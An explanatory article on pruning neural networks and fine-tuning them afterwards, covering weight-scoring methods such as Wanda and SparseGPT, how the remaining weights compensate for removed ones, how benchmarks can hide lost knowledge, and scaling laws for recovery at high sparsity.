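# Fine-tuning after pruning: what a pruned neural network recovers, and when it is too small to relearn

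## What are pruning and fine-tuning, and what does it mean for weights to know something?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, called weights. Each weight sets how strongly one unit of the network affects another. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network's outputs on example data come close to the right ones. Pruning removes some of the weights from a trained network, usually to make it smaller, faster or cheaper to run. This tends to make the network's outputs worse, so engineers often train it again. When this second training starts from the remaining weights and changes them in small steps, engineers call it fine-tuning.

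Fine-tuning usually restores at least some of the performance lost to pruning. It is harder to tell whether it also restores lost knowledge or whether the knowledge was never lost, and the answer depends on how one defines "knowledge".

The parent model is the trained network before pruning. Sparsity, or the pruning ratio, is the fraction of weights removed, so 90% sparsity leaves one weight in ten. Retraining means any training after pruning, including fine-tuning.

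### Train, prune, retrain

A layer of a network takes in several numbers and puts out several others. In the simplest kind, each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Here is a made-up layer with four inputs and two outputs, hence eight weights:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output A | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Output B | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.7 |

For the input (1, 1, 2, 1), output A is 0.8 − 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.0, and output B is 0.2 + 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.7 = 1.3. Suppose both are correct, so the first stage, ordinary training, has succeeded. Training started from random weights, then repeatedly measured the error (the "loss") and adjusted every weight in the direction that reduced it.

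The second stage is pruning, here with a crude rule that deletes every weight whose absolute value is below 0.4. This removes four of the eight weights, so the sparsity is 50%. A mask records the result as a grid of the same shape, with 1 for each weight kept and 0 for each weight fixed at zero. Row A of the mask is 1, 1, 0, 0 and row B is 0, 1, 0, 1. Output A drops from 1.0 to 0.3. Output B stays at 1.3 only because its two deleted contributions, +0.2 and −0.2, happened to cancel.

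The network is then retrained. Output A is 0.7 too low, so gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes each remaining weight in proportion to the error times that weight's input. With a step size (the "learning rate") of 0.1, the 0.8 becomes 0.87, the −0.5 becomes −0.43, and the output rises to 0.44. The deleted weights stay at zero. In *To prune, or not to prune*, Zhu and Gupta (2017) built this into their training software by masking the deleted weights so that they receive no updates. After many steps, the two remaining weights settle at 1.15 and −0.15, and output A is back at 1.0.

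Retraining fully recovers the parent's output on this input, but it makes the output worse on the input (1, 1, 0, 1). There the parent's output A is 0.4, while the pruned layer gives 0.3 before retraining and 1.0 after. The example is unfair because real retraining uses many inputs, but it shows that a layer can get the right output again on the retraining data without getting back the function that the parent computed.

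Practice varies most in the third stage. Han, Tran and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, retrained at a tenth or a hundredth of the original learning rate. They advised against giving the pruned layers new random values, because the features in a trained network have adapted to one another and gradient descent may not find them again. Mishra, Albericio Latorre and colleagues at NVIDIA (2021), in *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks*, also started from the surviving values but repeated the whole original training session with the same learning rates. This doubles the amount of training, but the engineer doesn't have to search for a shorter schedule that works well.

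### Choosing what goes

The rule in the example is the magnitude score, which ranks weights by their absolute value. But a weight's contribution to the output is the weight *times its input*. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a neuron that has two inputs, $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where $w_1$ is the smaller weight. Magnitude pruning always removes $w_1$. But $w_1x_1$ may be most of the output if $x_1$ is much larger than $x_2$, and then $w_2$ is the one to remove. Such differences in input size occur in large language models, which generate text by predicting it piece by piece. In models with more than roughly six billion weights, a few internal features take values about 100 times larger than the typical ones.

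Sun and colleagues' remedy, a method named Wanda, scores the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ as

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \|X_j\|_2$$

where $\|X_j\|_2$ is the overall size of input $j$ (the square root of its summed squares) across a small sample of text. Wanda then compares scores only within a row, so that every output loses the same share of its weights.

With the single input (1, 1, 2, 1) as the sample, the scores in row A of the toy layer are 0.8, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. Wanda therefore keeps the 0.3 weight and deletes the −0.5 weight. Output A is then 1.4, an error of 0.4, compared with 0.7 for magnitude pruning. The gap is also large in a real model. Sun and colleagues measured the average accuracy of the language model LLaMA-7B on seven tasks at 50% sparsity, with no retraining. The unpruned parent scored 60.0%, compared with 46.9% after magnitude pruning and 54.2% after Wanda. So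 much of the damage from magnitude pruning comes from its choice of which weights to remove.

Researchers have worried about removing the wrong weights since the field began. In 1989 Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, proposed ranking weights by saliency, the rise in training error that deleting each one would cause. They estimated it from the curvature of the error, assuming that each deletion acts independently of the others. They deleted the low-saliency weights, froze them at zero, retrained the network and repeated the process, much as modern pruning does. In 1993 Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, dropped the independence assumption and derived a formula, Optimal Brain Surgeon, that also corrects the surviving weights when one is deleted. In 2015 Han and colleagues returned to ranking weights by magnitude alone, on networks over twenty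 thousand times larger than the 1989 one. They made pruning popular by shrinking the image classifier AlexNet ninefold without loss of accuracy.

### What shape the holes take, and how fast they appear

Engineers use the score to find the weights that matter least. They also have to decide which patterns of removal to allow, and that choice depends partly on the hardware.

Unstructured pruning removes individual weights anywhere. The layer keeps its dimensions, with zeros scattered through it, and ordinary chips gain little from that. Mishra and colleagues describe the speed benefit as negligible and at times negative, even at 95% sparsity. Their alternative, 2:4 sparsity, keeps exactly two of every four neighbouring weights. (The magnitude mask above fits this pattern in both rows.) The chip stores the two remaining weights and a two-bit position for each. As *Compression Trinity* (2026)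 explains, the hardware uses these positions to fetch only the matching inputs and skips the multiplications by zero, which makes its arithmetic up to twice as fast.

Structured pruning removes whole units, such as rows, channels, layers or attention heads (the parts of a language model that relate one position in a text to another). Deleting output B from the toy layer would leave an ordinary layer with four weights and no zeros in place of the removed ones. In their 2023 survey, *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning*, Cheng, Zhang and Shi note that only structured pruning makes a network run faster without special hardware or software.

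The three kinds can leave very different networks at the same sparsity. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, cut Meta's Llama-3.1-8B roughly in half in several ways. One version has 16 layers instead of the parent's 32. Another keeps all 32 but makes each one narrower. The Wanda version has the same shape as the parent, but half its weights are zero. Each version has about 4.5 billion weights left. In general, finer cuts preserve more of the parent's performance at a given sparsity, but coarser cuts give more speed.

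Pace is a further choice. One-shot pruning removes everything in a single step and then retrains. Gradual (or iterative) pruning alternates small removals with spells of training. Removing 20% of the *original* weights per round leaves 80%, 60%, then 40%, whereas removing 20% of the *remaining* weights leaves 80%, 64%, then 51%. Zhu and Gupta use a smooth version with many small rounds at regular intervals, in which the sparsity still to be added shrinks with the cube of the time left. For a network that starts with all its weights, this gives

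$$s(u) = s_{\text{end}}\,\bigl(1 - (1 - u)^3\bigr)$$

where $u$ is the fraction of the pruning period that has passed and $s_{\text{end}}$ is the target sparsity. On the way from 0 to 90%, the network reaches 79% by the halfway point, and the last weights go slowly. The idea is to cut fast while spare weights are plentiful. Janusz, Wojnar and colleagues (2025), in *One Shot vs. Iterative*, compared the regimes directly, mostly on image networks, and found one-shot pruning better at low pruning ratios and iterative pruning better at high ones.

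### What counts as knowing

Researchers infer what a network knows from its behaviour, because they can't read a date or a rule of grammar directly from its weights. They look at roughly three kinds of behaviour. A model may recall a fact when asked, show a skill such as working through an arithmetic problem or following an instruction, or achieve a low loss, which for a language model means predicting unseen text well.

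Pruning can damage a model's reasoning while leaving its knowledge nearly intact, so testing only knowledge can miss the damage. One experiment in *UniComp* (2026) removed just under 10% of all weights from LLaMA-3.1-8B, confining the cuts to one region at a time: only the attention parts, only the other large blocks, only the first half of the layers, or only the second half. Wherever the cuts fell, scores on knowledge tests stayed at 93–97% of the unpruned model's, while scores on reasoning tests fell to between 10% and 21%.

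The same numbers are some evidence that facts aren't stored in one place, and the arithmetic of a layer is a reason to expect this. Every output is a sum over many weights, and every weight is used to process every input that reaches it. A weight's importance also depends on its neighbours. In row B of the toy layer, deleting either the 0.2 or the −0.1 alone shifts the output by 0.2, but deleting both leaves it unchanged. Hassibi and Stork found strong interactions of this sort in every problem they examined. A single weight can be indispensable, as in a nine-weight network of theirs where one wrong deletion made the task unlearnable, but in a network with billions of weights, it is rarely useful to think of one weight as storing a particular fact.

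### How a good score can hide a loss

Accuracy is the share of test questions that a model gets right, so losses and gains can offset each other. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) calls answers that change from right to wrong or back "flips", and found them on 5% of questions or more where accuracy had changed by 2% or less. In an extreme case from *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), a compressed model got the same score as the original on a 198-question test, with 34 answers newly wrong and 34 newly right. Both examples involve quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits and deletes none, but losses and gains can offset each other in the same way after pruning.

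The number of flips alone doesn't show whether pruning harmed a model. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports two pruned versions of Gemma-3-4B that made different choices from the unpruned model about equally often on school mathematics problems. The version pruned by magnitude lost 33.3 points of accuracy, while the one pruned with Wanda gained 4.8.

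Whether a model seems to know something also depends on the format of the test. In multiple choice, the evaluator typically offers four answers and checks which one the model rates most probable, so the model never has to produce the answer itself. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, took questions that the language model Qwen3-8B could answer both with and without a list of choices, then pruned the model to 50% sparsity with Wanda. For 39% of the Swahili questions and 12% of the English ones, the pruned model could still pick the right answer from a list but no longer produced it without one.

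Perplexity, the other common measure, can be calculated without asking the model questions. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability the model gives to each actual next word in a text, so lower perplexity means better predictions. If a model gives four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had chosen among four equally likely words each time.

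Because perplexity averages over every word, it barely changes when a model gets worse at predicting only a few. Suppose a 1,000-word text contains one date, and pruning cuts the probability the model assigns to that date from 50% to 0.5%. The model has effectively lost the fact, but if nothing else changes, its perplexity rises only from 8.00 to 8.04.

Something like this happens in real models. *Compressing LLMs* (2023), which introduced the LLM-KICK test suite, found no significant change in perplexity up to 45–60% compression, even though the models' abilities changed. According to the summary of those tests in *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026), models pruned in 2:4 patterns lost over 97% of their accuracy on one set of factual questions while their perplexity stayed reasonable.

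### Retained, relearned or lost

So when a pruned model's score climbs back during retraining, there are three things that may have happened.

The pruned model may have kept the knowledge in its surviving weights and needed only an adjustment to use it. Hoang, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Do Compressed LLMs Forget Knowledge?*, call such knowledge "displaced" rather than "forgotten". When Wen and colleagues asked when the Azores were discovered, the parent model answered "Around 1427" and the pruned model answered "the 15th century". But the beginning of the parent's answer was still the pruned model's third most probable way to start, and the pruned model chose the right date from a list. Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, conclude that much of the drop in performance after structured pruning is probably a failure to respond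 coherently to the prompt, and that the ability to follow instructions collapses well before knowledge does.

The model may instead have relearned the knowledge, meaning that the surviving weights no longer held it and the retraining data, or a teacher model whose outputs the pruned one copies, supplied it again. Needing a lot of data to recover is weak evidence of relearning. Mishra and colleagues found that the question-answering datasets normally used to fine-tune the language model BERT were too small to repair it after pruning, so they had to repeat its initial training on a large body of text. They thought the small datasets allowed too few updates, which would also fit a model that had kept the knowledge but whose weights needed a lot of adjustment.

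The remaining possibility is that the score rose but the knowledge stayed lost. The model may have got better at the format of the test, improved on other questions, or, like output A in the toy layer, learned to match the retraining data in a way that fails on other data. "Lost" here means that the retraining used didn't recover the knowledge. A longer run or better data might still bring it back.

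In principle, the choice of retraining data can show whether a pruned network kept a fact or relearned it. If the fact returns after retraining on text that neither contains nor implies it, the weights must have held it all along. If it returns only when the text includes it, the network more likely relearned it, though the text may have served as a reminder. If the average score rises but the fact doesn't return in either case, the average was measuring something else.

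## How can the remaining weights make up for those removed?

Removing a weight from a layer subtracts that weight times its input from the layer's output. The remaining weights act on other inputs, so they can replace the missing amount only if those inputs carry some of the same information. In the toy layer, gradient descent found a replacement in many small steps. For a single layer, one can also directly calculate the best replacement and how much damage would remain after it.

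### Two overlapping inputs

Suppose one output should equal $x_1 + x_2$, so both weights are 1. Each input has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is $r$. When $r = 1$, the inputs are always equal, and when $r = 0$, no multiple of one helps predict the other.

Now delete the weight on $x_2$. If the weight on $x_1$ stays at 1, the output is wrong by $x_2$, and the mean squared error is 1. If that weight can take any value $a$, the output is wrong by $(1-a)x_1 + x_2$, and the mean squared error is

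$$(1-a)^2 + 2(1-a)r + 1$$

This is smallest at $a = 1 + r$, where it equals $1 - r^2$. The adjustment therefore removes a fraction $r^2$ of the squared error.

| Correlation $r$ | Best new weight on $x_1$ | Squared error after adjustment | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.19 | 81% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

If $r = 1$, the deleted weight was redundant, and if $r = 0$, training the other weight further would not help. In between, the recovered share depends on the square of the correlation, so partial overlap helps less than one might expect.

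The adjustment also depends on the correlation being the same in new data. Suppose $r$ was 0.9 in the sample used to set the weight to 1.9, but the two inputs are uncorrelated in some other text. The squared error there is $0.9^2 + 1 = 1.81$, compared with 1 without the adjustment.

### The general rule

A real layer has thousands of inputs, and a deleted weight's input may overlap a little with many of the others. Hassibi and Stork's Optimal Brain Surgeon formula accounts for all these overlaps at once.

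Let $w$ be the list of all weights, $\delta$ a change to them, and $E$ the training error. For small changes,

$$E(w + \delta) \approx E(w) + g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

Here $g$ holds the slope of the error with respect to each weight. $H$, the Hessian, holds the second derivatives, which describe how the error curves as each pair of weights changes together. The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, so $g = 0$, and it ignores higher-order terms. The rise in error is then $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta$.

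Deleting weight $q$ means changing it by exactly $-w_q$. If $e_q$ is the vector with 1 in position $q$ and 0 elsewhere, this condition is $e_q^\top\delta + w_q = 0$. To find the cheapest change that satisfies it, combine the cost and the condition using a multiplier $\lambda$:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\delta + \lambda\,(e_q^\top\delta + w_q)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\delta$ to zero gives $\delta = -\lambda H^{-1}e_q$. Putting this into the condition gives $\lambda = w_q/[H^{-1}]_{qq}$, where $[H^{-1}]_{qq}$ is the $q$-th diagonal entry of the inverse Hessian. So the best change, and the rise in error that remains after it, are

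$$\delta = -\frac{w_q}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\,H^{-1}e_q, \qquad \text{cost} = \frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}}$$

In the two-input example, $H$ has 2 on the diagonal and $2r$ off it, so $[H^{-1}]_{22} = 1/(2(1-r^2))$. The formulas then give a shift of $+r$ in the first weight and an increase in error of $1 - r^2$, as before. Optimal Brain Damage ignores the off-diagonal entries, so it would estimate the increase as 1 for every value of $r$.

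If a weight is removed from a linear layer whose inputs average zero, and the remaining weights are adjusted optimally, the mean squared error added to the layer's output is the squared weight times the part of its input's variance that the other inputs can't predict. Removing a large weight can add almost no error if its input is nearly redundant, and so do less damage than removing a small weight whose input is unlike any other. If two inputs are copies of each other, either weight can be removed without adding error, but not both.

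Hassibi and Stork tested the rule on three small logic problems. Without retraining, it produced networks with 14, 15 and 4 weights that were as accurate as conventionally trained ones with 58, 39 and 39. In the nine-weight network where deleting the wrong weight made the task unlearnable, the rule removed a different weight, and adjusting the others brought the error to zero.

### Applying the rule to one layer at a time

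The main obstacle in a large model is the size of the Hessian, which has an entry for every pair of weights. For 8 billion weights that is 64 billion billion entries. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, avoided it by giving each layer a target of its own. Their method leaves the training error aside and tries to keep each pruned layer's output close to the original layer's output on a small sample of text:

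$$\min_{M,\,\hat W}\ \|WX - (M \odot \hat W)X\|_2^2$$

Here $W$ holds the original weights, $\hat W$ the adjusted ones, $M$ the mask and $X$ the layer's inputs, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. This error is exactly quadratic in the weights, so the Optimal Brain Surgeon formula is exact within a layer. The Hessian for each row is proportional to $XX^\top$, whose entries measure how strongly each pair of inputs overlaps.

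An exact solution is still too slow, because each row has its own mask and needs its own matrix inversion. SparseGPT avoids this by processing the columns from left to right. When it deletes a weight, it adjusts only the weights to its right in the same row, then freezes the column. At each step, the same columns remain adjustable in every row, so all the rows can share one sequence of inverses. However, weights deleted late in the sequence have few others left to compensate for them. SparseGPT also chooses the mask as it goes, 128 columns at a time, using estimates of the error each deletion would cause that account for earlier adjustments.

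SparseGPT needs a sample of only 128 passages of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), and it prunes a model with 175 billion weights in about four hours on a single chip. In Frantar and Alistarh's tests on OPT-1.3B, a model from Meta, adjusting the remaining weights greatly reduced the damage from pruning at 50% sparsity. The parent's perplexity was 14.6, and magnitude pruning raised it to about 17,000. AdaPrune, an older method that also selects weights by magnitude but then adjusts the rest layer by layer, reached 32.5. SparseGPT, which also improves the selection, reached 17.5. On OPT-175B, its perplexity was slightly lower than the parent's, at 8.21 compared with 8.35.

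Frantar and Alistarh suspect that larger models are easier to prune because they have more weights than they need. That would fit the two-input example, since spare weights are likely to overlap with others.

SparseGPT's shortcut probably leaves some recoverable damage in place. *Compression Trinity* describes OPTIMA, which takes a finished mask and solves for the best values of all the remaining weights in a layer. OPTIMA improved accuracy by up to 3.97% without training.

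### Errors that build up between layers

Even the best possible fit in every layer doesn't guarantee a good network, because pruned layers distort the inputs to the layers after them, and these distortions can grow from layer to layer.

*A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (Wagner, Roux and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to refit the remaining weights of LLaMA-3-8B after pruning it with Wanda to 2:4 sparsity. Refitting each weight matrix separately gave a perplexity of 19.2. Perplexity was 10.7 when they refitted half a transformer block at a time (a block is the repeating unit of a language model, made up of an attention part and a feed-forward part), using gradient descent to match each half's output to the parent's before moving on to the next. The individual matrices fitted about equally well either way, but when they ran together, the output of the separately refitted ones was much further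 from the parent's.

Enlarging the regions further, up to a quarter of the model, brought no consistent gain. The results depended on whether each region included a nonlinear step, meaning an operation other than a weighted sum. When Wagner and colleagues mixed matrices from the attention and feed-forward parts, with a nonlinear step in each group, perplexity was 12.1, much closer to the half-block result than to the separate fits. In a model with 72 billion weights, even the matrix-by-matrix method did almost as well as the block-by-block one, with perplexities of 5.96 and 5.86.

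These repairs also make it less important which weights are removed. In Qwen-2.5-7B at 2:4 sparsity, magnitude pruning gave a perplexity of 5,975 and Wanda gave 16.0. After Wagner and colleagues refitted the model block by block, the figures were 10.2 and 9.6. So magnitude pruning had removed the wrong weights, but the remaining ones could compensate for most of the loss. In the much smaller Qwen-2.5-0.5B, the gap was still wide after refitting, at 31.4 for magnitude pruning and 20.5 for Wanda. Hassibi and Stork's nine-weight network may be the extreme case, because it had no spare weights to compensate for a bad choice.

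### Smaller corrections

A full refit can change every remaining weight, but some much simpler corrections work nearly as well. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) describes one that an AI coding agent found while trying to fix a faulty method for choosing which weights to remove. The agent noticed that pruning shrank a layer's outputs unevenly, with some rows losing over half of their typical size and others less than a tenth. It wrote a ten-line correction that restores the balance across rows and columns.

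The correction cut perplexity by 18–50% in models with 125 million to 9 billion weights, across three model families and two pruning methods. It achieved 92% of the improvement that a full least-squares refit would give, which suggests that refitting a layer helps mostly by returning its outputs to roughly the right size. The repair in the two-input example also involved only rescaling one weight.

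These percentages compare the corrected model with the pruned one, so they don't measure how close it came to the original model. A 50% cut in perplexity would restore the original level if pruning had doubled it, but would leave perplexity at five times its original level if pruning had multiplied it by ten.

Structured pruning is harder to repair, because deleting a whole column removes the same input from every row. One simple remedy is to add the average of what is missing to each output as a constant. If $x_2$ in the example had an average of 3, a constant could restore that average but not the variation around it. A least-squares refit can restore some of the variation, but with a small sample it may rely on correlations that don't hold in other data.

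In *COEC*, Yu, Ling and colleagues (2026) rotate and rescale the matrix of remaining weights, which redirects signals without letting the weights change freely. They removed 30% of the columns in Llama-3.1-8B, using a version of Wanda that scores whole columns. COEC then lowered perplexity from 14.35 to 10.89, but average accuracy on seven tasks rose only from 47.4% to 48.9%. Much of the damage remained, since the corrected model with only 10% of its columns removed had a perplexity of 6.86 and an accuracy of 63.6%. The perplexity figures may also overstate the method's benefit, because the correction and the test used text from the same collection of Wikipedia articles.

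With a different rule for choosing columns, the plain constant gave lower perplexity than COEC on five of six models at 10% and 20% removal, but COEC gave lower perplexity on all six at 30%. Yu and colleagues explain that mild pruning mostly shifts the average output, which a constant can correct, while heavier pruning causes errors that vary with the input.

They also found that compensation doesn't return the weights to the parent's arrangement. In one model with 8 billion weights, deleting columns rotated the input directions that each layer responds to most strongly, by about 22 degrees on average. After compensation, the layers' outputs were closer to the parent's, but these directions were still 23 to 24 degrees away from the parent's.

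*Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026) directly measures how much the remaining parts can replace when the units removed are even larger, in this case the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of the model contains many small networks, the experts, and uses only a few of them for any given token. Refitting the remaining experts removed a median of 22% of each layer's output error on text not used for the fit, with a range of 14% to 76%. In the two-input example, a recovered share of 22% corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.47.

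### Adding back what the parent had

Another approach is to add back part of what pruning removed. In *Restoring Pruned Large Language Models via Lost Component Compensation*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran the same text through a model and its pruned version and recorded how the output of each attention head differed. They split these differences into separate directions, then trained the pruned model on a general set of instructions and answers to learn how much of each direction to add back. Each selected head gets one fixed vector, and together these vectors increase the number of weights by less than 0.05%.

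On LLaMA-7B, pruned with Wanda to 50% sparsity, the method raised average accuracy from 54.1% to 58.8%. The unpruned model scored 60.0%, so the method recovered about 80% of the lost accuracy. Perplexity improved much less, from 7.26 to 6.93, compared with 5.68 for the unpruned model. The method therefore reversed only about 21% of the increase in perplexity caused by pruning.

The gap makes sense because a fixed vector adds the same thing for every input. It can't by itself restore a particular date or name, but it can make certain kinds of answer more likely. When Feng and colleagues tuned the vectors for a set of yes-or-no questions, some of the vectors corresponded to the words "yes" and "no". In another test on the general instructions, they trained a plain vector without using the recorded differences, and accuracy still reached 57.1%. Tuning alone therefore produced roughly two-thirds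 of the gain.

### How much damage is left, and what fine-tuning adds

The table shows perplexities for models pruned with Wanda. The figures come from Wagner and colleagues (block-by-block refitting) and Feng and colleagues (lost components). The last column is the share of the rise in perplexity caused by pruning that remained after the correction.

| Correction | Model and sparsity | Parent | Pruned | Corrected | Damage left |
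|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block by block | LLaMA-3-8B, 50% | 5.83 | 9.14 | 7.68 | 56% |
| Block by block | LLaMA-3-8B, 2:4 | 5.83 | 21.85 | 10.31 | 28% |
| Block by block | Qwen-2.5-32B, 50% | 4.90 | 6.09 | 5.92 | 86% |
| Block by block | Qwen-2.5-32B, 2:4 | 4.90 | 8.00 | 5.97 | 35% |
| Lost components | LLaMA-7B, 50% | 5.68 | 7.26 | 6.93 | 79% |

None of these corrections brought perplexity back to the parent model's level. Block-by-block refitting removed a larger share of the damage at 2:4 sparsity, where pruning had done more harm, but the corrected models were still worse than those at unstructured 50% sparsity.

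Unlike these methods, ordinary fine-tuning can use new data and adjusts all the layers together to improve the final predictions, so later layers can correct for errors in earlier ones.

Adjusting the whole network together seems to add little on its own. For LLaMA-3-8B at 50% sparsity, Wagner and colleagues compared their block-by-block method with end-to-end retraining of a small set of added parameters. The block method used 2,048 text samples, took 1.4 hours and reached a perplexity of 7.68. End-to-end retraining used 131,072 samples, took 19 hours and reached practically the same perplexity, 7.70. They also fine-tuned all the weights of the smaller OPT-1.3B on 131,000 samples. This gave a perplexity of 15.85, slightly worse than the 15.60 they got by refitting half-blocks on 1,024 samples.

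New data could help more, because these experiments used so little. The 2,048 samples contain at most about 8 million tokens, whereas Xu and colleagues retrained their pruned models on 50 billion. A method that matches the parent's outputs aims only to reproduce what the parent did on the sample text, but training on new text trains the model to predict the actual next word. New text can therefore supply facts that the remaining weights no longer hold, as well as facts that the parent never learned.

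## How much performance comes back as more weights are removed?

Most of the corrections described so far repaired models at one or two fixed sparsities. To find out where repair stops working, researchers prune the same network to many sparsities and test it at each one, right after pruning and again after retraining. Plotting the retrained scores against the fraction of weights removed gives a recovery curve, which usually starts flat, close to the unpruned network's score, and then falls. The flat part extends to about 90% of weights removed in some old image networks, but there was almost none in a small code-writing model pruned in a 2026 experiment.

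### Nine-tenths of an image network

In 2015, Han and colleagues measured how AlexNet's accuracy changed as they removed more of its weights. Without retraining, they could remove half of the weights without losing accuracy, but accuracy was falling by the time a third remained. With retraining, accuracy didn't start to drop sharply until about a tenth remained. A single cycle of pruning and retraining shrank the network fivefold without loss of accuracy, and repeated cycles shrank it ninefold.

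The result was similar on VGG-16, a larger image classifier. In the table, top-1 error is the share of images for which the network's first guess is wrong, and top-5 error is the share for which none of its first five guesses is right.

| Network | Weights before | Weights after | Sparsity | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 61 million | 6.7 million | 89% | 42.78% → 42.77% | 19.73% → 19.67% |
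| VGG-16 | 138 million | 10.3 million | 93% | 31.50% → 31.34% | 11.32% → 10.88% |

Both pruned networks were very slightly more accurate than the originals. Han and colleagues also saw improvements at some lower sparsities and attributed them to less overfitting, because a smaller network has less room to memorise quirks of its training images. For AlexNet's top-1 error, the difference is about five images out of 50,000, so it's safer to treat the two versions as equally accurate.

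These sparsities partly reflect how the two networks distribute their weights. VGG-16 could lose 93% of its weights largely because one very redundant layer held 103 million of the 138 million, and that layer kept only 4% of them. The convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns, each kept between 22% and 58%. Retraining AlexNet took 173 hours, more than twice the 75 hours of its original training.

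### Flat, sloping and collapsed

Rosenfeld, Frankle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Predictability of Pruning Across Scales*, looked for a formula to describe the whole curve. They pruned ResNets, image classifiers that come in many depths and widths, removing 20% of the remaining weights in each round. After each round they reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training and trained to the end again. This method, called rewinding, may produce different curves from ordinary fine-tuning.

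They plotted error against density, the fraction of weights kept, with both on logarithmic scales. Each curve had three regions:

- a low plateau, where the pruned network's error is about the same as the parent's
- a straight slope, where error rises as a power of the density
- a high plateau, where the network has lost nearly everything and further pruning makes little difference

A single expression covers all three. If $d$ is the density, $\epsilon_0$ the parent's error and $\epsilon_{\text{high}}$ the error on the high plateau, then the predicted error is

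$$\hat\epsilon(d) = \epsilon_0\left[\frac{d^2 + p^2\,(\epsilon_{\text{high}}/\epsilon_0)^{2/k}}{d^2 + p^2}\right]^{k/2}$$

where $k$ is the steepness of the slope and $p$ is roughly the density at which the slope runs into the high plateau. Take an invented network with a parent error of 8%, a high plateau of 80%, $k = 1$ and $p = 0.01$:

| Weights kept | 100% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 1% | 0.1% |
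|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error after retraining | 8% | 8% | 11% | 18% | 31% | 57% | 80% |

Removing the first half of the weights barely raises the error after fine-tuning. As the fraction of weights kept falls from 10% to 2.5%, each halving multiplies the error by somewhat less than two.

On the slope, the expression is close to $\epsilon_{\text{high}}\,(p/d)^k$, which does not contain $\epsilon_0$. So once a network is well into this region, its error depends on how much of the network is left and hardly at all on how accurate the parent was.

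A version of the formula with five constants fitted well. Across more than 4,000 pruned networks, its predictions were typically off by 6% of the measured error, while repeating the same experiment with different random seeds changed the error by about 3%. The formula does not capture the slight improvement that often appears at mild sparsity, which Han and colleagues also saw.

The five-constant version also accounts for the size of the parent. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that networks with the same value of $l^{\phi} w^{\psi} d$ have about the same error once they are sparse enough, where $l$ is depth, $w$ is width, $d$ is density, and $\phi$ and $\psi$ are fitted constants. A wide ResNet at 95% sparsity can therefore match a narrow one at a much lower sparsity. This is one reason networks don't all stop recovering at the same sparsity.

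Their formula also implies that the smallest network with a given error comes from taking a larger, more accurate parent and pruning it part of the way down the slope, until its error has risen to the target. Taking a parent that already has the target error and pruning it to the edge of its plateau leaves more weights than necessary, and so does starting with too large a parent.

### A law for retraining language models

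The ResNet formula has no term for the amount of retraining, because each network repeated nearly the whole original training run. That is rarely affordable for a large language model. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *P2 Law*, therefore fitted a formula that includes the amount of text used:

$$L = L_0 + \left(\frac{1}{\rho}\right)^{\gamma}\left(\frac{1}{N_0}\right)^{\delta}\left(\frac{N_C}{N_0^{\alpha}} + \frac{D_C}{D^{\beta}} + E\right)$$

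The symbols are:

- $L$, the pruned model's loss after retraining (its perplexity is $e^L$)
- $L_0$, the parent's loss
- $\rho$, the pruning rate, or sparsity, written as a fraction
- $N_0$, the number of weights in the parent
- $D$, the number of tokens of text used for retraining
- $N_C$, $D_C$, $E$, $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\delta$, constants fitted to the results

Everything after $L_0$ is the remaining damage. The expression in large brackets comes from an earlier law for training language models from scratch, in which loss falls with more weights and more text. The two factors in front scale the damage according to the pruning rate and the size of the parent.

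The exponent $\gamma$ has to be negative because $1/\rho$ shrinks as more weights are removed, and a positive $\gamma$ would mean that heavier pruning does less damage. The fitted values run from −0.97 to −1.28, so doubling the pruning rate multiplies the remaining damage by between 2.0 and 2.4. A negative $\gamma$ also makes the damage go to zero when nothing is removed, as it should.

Now suppose that the supply of text is unlimited. As $D$ grows, $D_C/D^{\beta}$ shrinks to zero, and the loss approaches

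$$L_\infty = L_0 + \left(\frac{1}{\rho}\right)^{\gamma}\left(\frac{1}{N_0}\right)^{\delta}\left(\frac{N_C}{N_0^{\alpha}} + E\right)$$

If the last bracket is positive, the pruned model never reaches its parent's loss, however long it trains.

For Llama-3.1-8B with 33% of its weights removed as whole layers, the formula gives a loss about 0.31 above the parent's after a billion tokens of retraining, which is a 36% higher perplexity. This calculation counts weights in billions and tokens in millions, the units that match the losses plotted by Chen and colleagues. Unlimited text would reduce the gap to about 0.11, or a 12% higher perplexity. Progress towards that limit is very slow because, with $\beta = 0.23$, halving the 0.20 that more text can remove takes about 20 times as much text. Even 20 billion tokens would leave a gap of 0.21.

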